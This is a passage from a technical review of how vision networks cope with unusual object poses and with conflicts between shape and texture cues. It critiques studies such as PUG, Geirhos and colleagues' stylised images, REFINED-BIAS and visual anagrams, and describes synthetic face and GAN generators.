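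ResNet-50 scored 43.5 points lower on objects rotated in yaw than on ImageNet photographs, but the salt-flat background and the uneven quality of the assets may account for part of the difference. *PUG* does not report the accuracy in the default scene, which would show how large that part is. It should be easy to compute, because the dataset includes the default views and their settings.

*PUG* gives a different argument that the changed factors, not the rendering, cause most of the failures. A ResNet-101 labelled at least one image correctly in all but three of the 151 classes, and the paper concludes that the failures in those 148 classes are probably due to the changed factors. But one success is weak evidence. The network recognised 0.31% of the locomotive images, or about one in 320, and a network that could barely recognise the rendered locomotive even in the default scene could still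 reach that figure.

Comparing rotations with each other avoids much of this difficulty, because the assets and background are the same. All five networks did much better with yaw than with pitch or roll. There is one complication, which is that the six yaw values include 0°, the default orientation, while the values for object pitch and roll start at 45°. This could make yaw look easier than it is. Suppose that turning an object in yaw really did as much damage to ResNet-50 as turning it in pitch. The five turned views would then average 23.6%, and the default accuracy d would have to satisfy

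(d + 5 × 23.6)/6 = 38.0,

which gives d = 110%. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, yaw must be the easier rotation for ResNet-50. For the other four networks, d would have to be higher still.

This fits the small gap on CO3D. The rendering may still contribute to the difference, because the makers of 3D assets have little reason to finish an object's underside as carefully as its front and back.

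The networks also did better when the camera rolled than when the object did, by 4 points for ResNet-50 and by 7 to 10 for the other four. Since a rolling camera also turns the background, this resembles Abbas and Deny's finding that the best networks do better when the whole image turns than when only the object does. But part of a rolled object may also sink into the salt flat, which could explain some of the difference.

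The appendix to *PUG* also reports how feature vectors respond to viewpoint in PUG: Animals, using the cosine measure described earlier. When the camera moved in yaw, the features of different animals showed little or no tendency to change in the same direction. There is little reason to expect that they would, because moving the camera around an elephant may hide its trunk, while the same movement around a turtle hides nothing comparable.

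### How people compare

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested people and networks on the same images. These were renderings of 51 objects without backgrounds, in 51 upright and 96 rotated views. For each image, the observer chose between the right label and a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern immediately followed to interrupt further processing. The participants then saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer.

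| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Given enough time, people recognized rotated objects as accurately as upright ones, while five large vision networks lost more than 30 points of accuracy. The networks (SWAG, BEiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT) were among the more robust in Abbas and Deny's study. Rendering is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the same networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on renderings within 10° of upright. That result is also evidence against a broad reading of Alcorn and colleagues' 8° to 10° figures.

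The choice of images lowered the networks' scores. Ollikka and colleagues used Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to select the poses, and included 45 rotated images because that network had failed on them. The five networks averaged 54.2% on these images and 80.0% on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, on which people were nearly perfect. Ollikka and colleagues estimated that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that rate gives the five networks an average of about 76% instead of 67.1%, so the selection explains only part of their gap with people.

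Removing the 45 images still leaves another source of bias. The wrong option in each question was also one of EfficientNet's predictions, so similar networks may be more likely than people to choose it.

People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks on rotated objects. It would be tempting to conclude that a network works like a hurried person, but the two made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency. If two observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

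c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. If the observed share is c_obs, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the images. If they agreed in this way on 79%, κ would be 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of the 40-millisecond participants.

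Some of the examples suggest a reason. All five networks misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. All five correctly classified a jellyfish that most people mistook for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues think that people in a hurry rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. They base this on selected images, so it is a hypothesis that the experiments on shape and texture can test.

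The multimodal models' scores varied much more. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on rotated objects, slightly worse than guessing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6% and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people. With 96 rotated images, a score of 97.7% means only about two errors. It is unclear from the experiment why Gemini did so well, but its result refutes the general claim that unusual poses defeat neural networks, at least when the network only has to choose between two labels. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the low scores should not be taken to describe current systems.

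The human results partly answer the question about Alcorn and colleagues' pose space, since the experiment did not test people on objects that were tiny with distance or extended beyond the frame. Rotation by itself does not stop people from recognising a familiar object, so the networks' errors on rotated objects at a reasonable size are real failures.

### From one object to another

Training AlexNet on unusual poses helped much less with new objects than with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet together with misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

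The network had learned to recognise a particular fire truck from almost any angle, but this barely helped it recognise a different one. Since there was only one 3D model for each class, the network could have memorised that model's paintwork and parts. The experiment shows that 30 objects are too few, but Alcorn and colleagues leave open the possibility that many more would help.

A related question is whether a network that has seen some categories only from the front and others only from the side can recognise all of them from both. Both the category and the viewpoint are familiar, and only the combination is new. *PUG* cites Biased-Cars as a dataset for studying such combinations. Madan and colleagues published it in 2022, and it contains about 450,000 synthetic images in five categories.

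The experiments with PUG: Animals show that training a network on images where a factor varies for some objects does not always help it recognize others. Training a ResNet-50 with every texture for at least ten animals and only some textures for the rest improved its recognition of the missing combinations, but doing the same with backgrounds made that recognition worse. A network trained on medium-sized animals did well on small and large ones, while one trained only on small animals did worse on the other sizes. Results for one factor are therefore a poor guide to another, and pose may behave like any of these.

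### Matching views instead of naming objects

More recent studies examine whether a model can recognize that two views show the same thing, without requiring it to name the object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision transformers on video frames of real objects in 15 categories, including sofas, sinks and toy cows. The models included CLIP and three generations of DINO, a family of networks trained on images without labels.

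They stored feature vectors for small patches of some views, along with each patch's correct category. To label a patch in a new view, the program looked up the 30 most similar stored patches. The score was the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. With stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, DINOv3 scored 0.809 on the angles in between. With only the 0° view, it scored 0.773 on views from 15° to 90° away. CLIP fell from 0.755 to 0.701 in the same comparison, and TIPS, another image-text model, fell from 0.667 to 0.462.

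Most models' scores fell gradually as the angle increased, and the steepest losses came with the first small turns. Lilova and colleagues defined a breaking point as a loss of at least 10% of the model's 0° score in a single 15° step. Only TIPS had one, at 30°.

These losses are smaller than those on rendered objects, but the task is also easier. The stored patches come from the same set of objects as the test views, so a model can match a sofa's colour and fabric without using its shape. As in CO3D, the camera moves around the objects, but the objects are not overturned. The average also includes the background, which every model labelled well.

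*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) uses a task that depends more directly on shape. Each trial shows two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and the observer picks the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are abstract shapes without names. More than 300 people supplied about 25,000 trials.

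Bonnen and colleagues tested people and models on picking the odd one out of three images, and rescaled accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score. People averaged 78.9% and DINOv2-Large 28.5%, or about 86% and 52% correct before rescaling. VGGT, a network trained on several views of the same scene to predict camera positions and depth, reached 83.0% without any training on the odd-one-out task. Its score was not significantly different from the human score.

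People also did worse on trials where VGGT was less certain. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT separated the matching pair from the odd object. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so the correlation for individual trials would be lower.

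The scores for VGGT and DINOv2 are less directly comparable than they appear. DINOv2 processed each image alone, and Bonnen and colleagues then computed one similarity for each pair of images and picked the image least similar to the others. They gave VGGT both images of a pair together, which let it compare them part by part, and used its own estimate of how reliable its depth predictions were.

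DINOv2-Large is also the first stage of VGGT, and Bonnen and colleagues describe this stage as frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed. If so, DINOv2's features must already have contained the information VGGT used to match the views, and DINOv2 scored low because a single similarity value failed to capture it. Alcorn and colleagues had suggested that recognisers would benefit from information about 3D structure, and VGGT's result supports this for matching shapes. The result does not show that such a network could name an overturned bus, because VGGT produces depths and camera positions, not labels.

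## Shape and texture: images whose cues disagree

Ollikka and colleagues suspected that people in a hurry rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. The best-known evidence for such a difference comes from an earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly answered with the shape and networks with the texture. The paper's title is now a common summary of how convolutional networks recognize objects, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers made the pictures.

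### How to give a cat elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. They converted 160 photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing just because its training data included none, which is another example of the domain gap. To get pictures that looked more like photographs, the researchers then used neural style transfer, which Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016.

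Style transfer starts from a picture that supplies the content, here the cat, and one that supplies the style, here the elephant skin. A convolutional network trained to classify objects processes both. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in one of its layers. To preserve the content, the program keeps the new picture's responses close to the cat's at every position, by making

L_content = Σ_ik [F_ik(new) − F_ik(cat)]²

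small. For the style, it computes a Gram matrix,

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

which records how strongly filters i and j respond in the same places, added up over the whole picture. It then makes

L_style = Σ_ij [G_ij(new) − G_ij(skin)]²

small, usually in several layers at once. The program adjusts the pixels of the new picture step by step until a weighted sum of the two losses is low.

The Gram matrix records which features occur together, but not where they occur. Suppose an image has four positions, and one filter responds to vertical edges and another to grey. If both filters' responses are (1, 0, 1, 0), the matrix entry for the pair is 2. Rearranging the positions doesn't change the entry, because edges and grey still occur together twice. If the responses to grey are (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, because edges and grey never occur together.

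This is a reasonable definition of texture, but it does not exclude shape. A filter in a deep layer responds to a patch that may be dozens of pixels wide, which can contain an eye or the neck of a bottle. The Gram matrix will then carry that shape over as part of the "texture".

### 1,280 pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. For each, they collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three pictures of textures. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Most man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so their textures showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The researchers replaced any source picture that at least one of four networks misclassified.

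They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same category, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape bias = n_s/(n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture.

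| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The gap between people and networks is very large, although AlexNet was not far from an even split between shape and texture. VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias. Gatys and colleagues had taken their features from a VGG network, and pictures tuned to match a texture in those features may be especially likely to draw texture answers from another VGG network. The score also ignores answers that match neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

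Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph was rendered in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They used a different method of style transfer from the one used for the test pictures, so that the network could not learn the quirks of those pictures. This network's shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The same architecture can therefore favour either shape or texture, and they concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet rather than from the networks' design. The result also counters the objection that the test pictures contain no usable shape.

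A network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A BagNet, for example, uses only small patches of an image and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, it had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on the painted versions, it did so for only 10.0%.

The paper also claims that shape bias makes networks more robust to noise, bad weather and other image damage, but the evidence is mixed. On a standard set of 15 kinds of damage, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged an error score of 76.7. Training on painted images alone gave a slightly worse score of 77.3, despite the 81% shape bias. Training on both ordinary and painted images lowered the score to 69.3. The greater variety of training images may have helped more than the preference for shape.

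### Animal skins on 3D objects

A renderer can create the same conflict without style transfer by wrapping one object's mesh in another's texture. Leclerc and colleagues did this with seven animal skins, including zebra, elephant and crocodile. They report using eight 3D models, for 56 combinations, but their footnote lists ten, among them a mug, a teapot, a hammer and a lemon. They rendered the objects in many poses and tested a ResNet-18.

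The new textures reduced accuracy by 90 to 95% on images that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, and all seven skins had about the same effect. The most common wrong answers usually fitted the skin better than the object. The main exception was the pitcher, which the network most often labeled a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape. The shape-bias score would not count "vase" because it is the wrong label for a pitcher, even though the network evidently used shape to reach it.

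These images avoid some weaknesses of style transfer, because the texture stays on the object and the shading still follows its true form. But each change removed the normal surface and added a misleading one, so either could have caused the fall in accuracy. Rendering the same objects in plain grey would have separated the two effects.

The choice of classes also favours texture. Zebra stripes are almost enough to identify a zebra, while a hammer or a spatula has little surface pattern. The experiment did not include the reverse case, such as a zebra with the surface of a mug, which the network might well have classified as a zebra. The study confirms that a distinctive texture can override shape in realistic renderings, but the measured size of the effect applies only to animal skins on a few objects and to one small network.

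### Objections to the stylised pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original test. The first is the leak described above, that the texture picture also contributes local shapes and colours. In one of their examples, a boat has the "texture" of chairs, and pieces of chairs are visible. Such a picture combines the outline of one object with parts of another, so an answer of "chair" doesn't show that the network used texture in the ordinary sense.

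Their second objection is that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. Networks collect evidence from the whole picture, so the texture class gets more area than the shape class. Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiment supports this. They cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker, even though the outline was now the only shape cue. Geirhos and colleagues considered these results much harder to interpret because the two cues were less clearly distinct. The images of 3D objects also had texture only on the object itself, and the networks still gave mostly texture answers, so the background cannot be the whole explanation.

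The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to look for outlines. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict experiment with written labels to test it.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy a recogniser loses when one cue is missing. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disturbs its global shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shapes such as wheels and ears. A bilateral filter smooths out texture but keeps strong edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written labels.

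The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

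The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues had also said that the bias came from the training data, so the second conclusion contradicts their work less than it seems to.

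By the paper's own measurements, the shuffling removes more shape than the filter removes texture, so the 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable. A nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture in a sample of ImageNet photographs, measured by fine contrast and detail. The 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, measured by edges. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore seem to depend more on shape.

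Shuffling also adds straight edges along every seam, and a network may react to these as well as to the missing shapes. The two texture scores could not detect these edges, because they compare fine detail before and after the change and count any increase as "no change". The 6 × 6 shuffle scored a perfect 1 for preserved texture, which shows only that fine detail did not decrease. Its pieces are 37 pixels wide, so they also break up larger textures, such as a giraffe's patches.

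Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may leave blocks and smoothing that themselves affect networks. They add that some modern training methods resemble the alterations. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of each training picture, which adds artificial straight edges. Training on such pictures may partly explain the higher score of the ResNet-50 with modern training.

The choice of photographs probably made texture seem less important too. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs are likely to contain several strong cues, so the network can do without one. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The task was also harder because it included distinguishing dog breeds, and Chesapeake Bay retrievers were among the classes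 most harmed by the filter. Zebras were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, probably because of their stripes.

Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, so I don't think the choice of photographs explains the whole result. But the alterations were still unequal in strength, which affects every class.

Comparing the network with people avoids part of this problem, because both saw the same altered pictures. With the filter, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20.5%. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, people lost 23.7% and the network lost 72.4%. The network thus depended more than people on both cues, and the proportional difference was larger for texture. This is compatible with the original contrast between people and networks.

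Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of images. The texture filter reduced performance much more for networks trained on satellite and aerial images than for those trained on ordinary photographs. Removing colour greatly reduced the performance of most networks trained on medical images. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in texture, and colour often matters in diagnosis. Claims about which cues convolutional networks use should therefore specify the training images.

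### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, return to the stylised pictures and find three problems. One is that the cues are unclear and unequal. In a picture that combines the shape of a keyboard with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard is hard to make out. Twenty-two people who were asked to name both cues got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 if everyone agrees, 0 if people agree no more than by chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

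These figures change how the human score of 95.9% looks. Suppose an observer has no preference at all, recognises the shape in 78% of the pictures and the texture in 42%, independently, and picks at random when both are clear. The observer sees only the shape in 45% of the pictures, only the texture in 9% and both in 33%. The shape bias would be

(45 + 16.5)/(45 + 9 + 33) ≈ 71%.

People do still prefer shape, since 95.9% is well above this, but an unbiased person would not score 50% on these pictures. The unclear textures may also explain the result of one of the original controls. Geirhos and colleagues told some participants to ignore the shape and choose the texture, and these participants still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this to mean that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape, but perhaps the participants often could not tell what the texture was.

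Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network gets either cue right. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at texture. Kim and colleagues show this with quantised networks, which store their numbers with less precision to save memory. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell but the shape bias on the stylised pictures rose. That rise is weak evidence that the networks had come to see more like people.

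The remaining problem is that the test considers only a few of the labels a network can give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". Averaged over convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the restricted list gave 20% correct for shape and 30% for texture, while the full list gave 4% and 21%. Shape's share of the combined total was therefore 40% with the restricted list and 16% with the full one. Restricting the labels made the networks look less biased towards texture, so correcting this problem alone would strengthen the original conclusion.

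### A benchmark without conflict

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues offer REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each contain one cue. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, appear as white contours on black. Ten others, such as cheetah, strawberry and dishrag, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right label among all of a network's answers:

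sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i.

A correct label scores 1/2 if the network ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can do well on both. Separate scores would also distinguish a network with 8% and 2% from one with 80% and 20%, even though the ratio is the same. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

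Kim and colleagues then compared the two benchmarks on 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They expected four types of training to increase the preference for shape, and they expected no effect from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. The results on REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, while those on the stylised pictures matched two and showed a large increase in shape bias from adversarial training.

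This is weak validation because it assumes the expectations were right. Nobody had independently established that adversarial training does not change models' use of shape, and if the designers' intuitions are wrong, a benchmark that matches them may be wrong in the same way.

The new score also depends on which classes supply the images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS and 0.77 on the stylised pictures. The first figure comes from comparing contours of hourglasses with patches of cheetah, and a different choice of objects could raise or lower it. When Kim and colleagues included classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the effects of shape-focused training became inconsistent.

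White contours on black also bring back the problem of unfamiliar-looking images, which led Geirhos and colleagues to give up line drawings. Choosing objects with distinctive outlines helps. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classified 46% of the contours correctly on average, compared with 63% of the textures, but part of that difference may come from how unfamiliar the contours look. The separate scores are a clear improvement on the ratio, but I have less confidence in the 0.49 as a measure of ResNet-50's bias between shape and texture.

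### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed pictures to test directly whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of the tests above does. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

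A diffusion model makes the two pictures together, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Let z be the unfinished picture, Π the operation that rearranges its pieces, and ε(z, caption) the noise that the model predicts. At every step the program uses

ε = ε(z, "wolf") + Π⁻¹ ε(Πz, "elephant").

The model predicts the noise once for each arrangement of the pieces, puts the second prediction back in the original order and adds the two predictions. The picture gradually comes to fit both captions. Because both arrangements use the same pieces, a network that only counts local textures and parts has no basis for giving the two pictures different labels.

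The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1%. Making a network worse at texture cannot raise the score.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images, scored 77.8%, although their accuracy on ImageNet photographs was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). DINOv2, trained without labels, also did well (61.1% for one version), and the best networks came close to people. So the claim that networks rely on texture and people rely on shape no longer holds for all networks, even if it was fair for those of 2018.

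The score correlates only moderately with shape bias on the stylised pictures (r = 0.64). Training on painted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on the anagram results. A network can evidently learn to ignore surface texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. This lends some independent support to Kim and colleagues' doubts about the effect of adversarial training on the stylised test.

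The researchers also restricted DINOv2's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches. Limiting each patch in a middle layer to its near neighbours lowered the score sharply, while limiting it to patches further away hardly changed the score. Recognising the anagrams therefore depended on combining distant parts of the picture, which is good evidence that the test measures what it is meant to.

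Rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns at their borders, which a model could use as a shortcut. Doshi and colleagues checked this with three BagNets, which can use patches up to 33 pixels wide. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which rules out very small patterns at the borders. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a model could still use a pattern covering two or three pieces, which would be too big for a BagNet but much smaller than the whole animal.

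The anagrams also look like black paintings on grey, because the captions specified that style. SigLIP was probably trained on many paintings from the web, while ImageNet contains mostly photographs. Some of SigLIP's advantage may come from this difference in training data, although the networks trained on painted images did not benefit much. Testing each network on ordinary generated paintings of the same nine animals and objects, without shared pieces, would show how much of its failure is due to the style.

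### Printed tools

With a 3D printer, researchers can change an object's surface and still photograph it with a real camera. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) used a camera on a robot arm to photograph ten ordinary tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. Eight models that take images and produce text then described each object. One metric was CIDEr, which compares the words of a caption with a human description and gives more weight to unusual words.

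Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on the ordinary tools, averaged 1.43 on them and 0.60 on the printed ones. BLIP-2's average fell from 0.94 to 0.13. In one of the more bizarre mistakes, a model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

Tavella and colleagues describe the printed objects as geometrically similar counterparts of the real tools, but only a hammer, a screwdriver and an adjustable wrench appear in both sets. The ordinary set also includes pliers, tweezers and a multimeter, while six of the ten printed objects are nuts or bolts. A wing nut seen from above may be harder to recognise than a pair of pliers, regardless of material.

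The scoring adds another difference. Every human description of a printed object begins with "plastic" and a colour, so a caption that correctly says "hammer" still loses points for leaving them out. The scores also vary widely from object to object, with standard deviations of 1.83 and 0.71 for Qwen. With ten objects in each set, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.83²/10 + 0.71²/10) ≈ 0.62,

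so the fall of 0.83 is only about 1.3 standard errors. The study shows that these models make serious mistakes with printed objects. To learn whether the surface causes them, one would have to print copies of the same ten tools and ask only what each object is.

### Preference and reliance

The stylised pictures test which cue a recogniser follows when two cues disagree, while shuffling and smoothing test how much its performance drops when one cue is missing from an otherwise ordinary picture. The results can differ without either being wrong, as a simple hypothetical network illustrates.

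Suppose the network adds up points for each label. In a photograph of a cat, the outline gives "cat" 1 point, parts such as ears and paws give 4, and the fur gives 2. The best wrong label has 3 points. Smoothing away the fur leaves 5 points, and a coarse shuffle that destroys only the outline leaves 6, so the network still picks "cat" in both cases. A fine shuffle that destroys the outline and the parts leaves 2, so it picks the wrong label. By this test, the network relies on local shape and hardly needs texture.

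Suppose that style transfer gives the cat elephant skin and half of the cat's parts are replaced by elephant parts. "Cat" gets 1 point for the outline and 2 for the remaining parts, while "elephant" gets 2 for its parts and 2 for the skin. "Elephant" wins 4 to 3, and the shape-bias score counts this as a texture answer. Burgert and colleagues propose much the same explanation for the original result, that networks answered "elephant" because of local shapes that came with the texture.

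A network's preference between cues and its reliance on any one cue would differ even if style transfer and shuffling were perfect. If the best wrong label for the ordinary cat had 1 point instead of 3, the network would still label the cat correctly after any of the three alterations, because each leaves at least 2 points for "cat". It would rely on no single cue, but it would still call the cat with elephant skin an elephant. That preference matters to someone building a robot for a kitchen with zebra-print mugs. Accuracy on smoothed pictures is more useful if the main danger is a dirty or badly focused lens.

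## Learned generators: face models, GANs and diffusion models

A renderer can draw a mug only if somebody has built a 3D mug, and several of the experiments above used a single 3D asset to represent a whole class. Learned generators get their variety from data instead. Researchers fit a statistical model to hundreds of scans or billions of photographs, then sample new examples from it. The newest generators produce images that look much more like photographs than most renderings do, but they are harder to control. A scene file stores the mug's angle as a number, whereas a diffusion model prompted with "a mug lying on its side" may produce an upright one.

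### Faces built from an average

The Basel Face Model, which supplied the faces for two studies described earlier, is a 3D morphable model. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter introduced this kind of model in 1999. Its makers scan a few hundred heads and align the scans so that, for example, the same vertex marks the tip of the nose on every face. They then average the scans and find the main ways in which faces differ from the average. A new face has the shape s and the surface colours t, where

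s = s̄ + Σ_i α_i σ_i u_i and t = t̄ + Σ_i β_i τ_i w_i.

Here s̄ and t̄ are the averages, u_i and w_i are the components of variation, and σ_i and τ_i measure how much the scanned faces vary along each component. Drawing the weights α_i and β_i from a standard normal distribution gives a random but plausible face. A renderer then produces an image of the face from a chosen angle and under chosen lighting. If the weights stay fixed while the angle changes, the images show the same person from different sides.

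A statistical face model keeps a renderer's exact control over pose and light, but doesn't give exact control over facial features. Its components are statistical, so changing one weight may widen the jaw, lengthen the nose and make the face look older at the same time. The faces look like smooth masks, usually without hair, and a model built mostly from scans of Europeans represents other faces poorly.

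In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) generated faces with a morphable model and trained AlexNet and VGG-16 to identify them. They left certain poses or lighting conditions out of the training images and plotted recognition against pose and lighting. Both networks performed surprisingly well under unfamiliar lighting and with large gaps in the range of poses. VGG-16 did better than AlexNet, mainly because it generalised better to unseen poses. Both had difficulty when the range of poses differed between people, for example when some were shown only from the front and others only from the side. Differences between rendered and real images could not explain these failures, because the training and test faces came from the same generator. Kortylewski and colleagues also reported that their findings held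 for networks trained on real photographs.

### Directions in a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. No entry in z has an assigned meaning, so the experimenter has to find out how to change z to alter one attribute of the image.

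Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. They generated many faces, asked people to rate attributes such as skin tone, hair length and age, and fitted a linear model that predicts each rating from z. For attribute j, the model gives a direction n_j along which the rating rises fastest. Moving z along the direction for hair length produces a series of faces with increasingly long hair.

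The directions often overlap. With unit vectors, a step of length 1 along n_hair also changes the predicted skin tone by n_hair · n_skin. Suppose z had only two entries, with n_hair = (0.6, 0.8) and n_skin = (1, 0). A step towards longer hair would then change skin tone by 0.6. The standard remedy, orthogonalisation, subtracts the shared part:

v = n_hair − (n_hair · n_skin) n_skin = (0, 0.8).

A step along v raises the hair score by 0.64 without changing predicted skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues used several such directions to make grids of matched faces, which they called transects, with, for example, hair length varying along one side and skin tone along the other.

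Orthogonalisation removes only the overlap that the linear model captures. Lengthening the hair might still add make-up if nobody had rated make-up. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people annotate the generated faces too, and used these annotations to adjust for the remaining correlations. They avoided using a trained classifier for this because its biases would have affected the measurements. The annotations also served as the correct answers, since a generated face has no gender of its own. An "error" therefore meant that the output of the classifier being tested differed from how people perceived the face.

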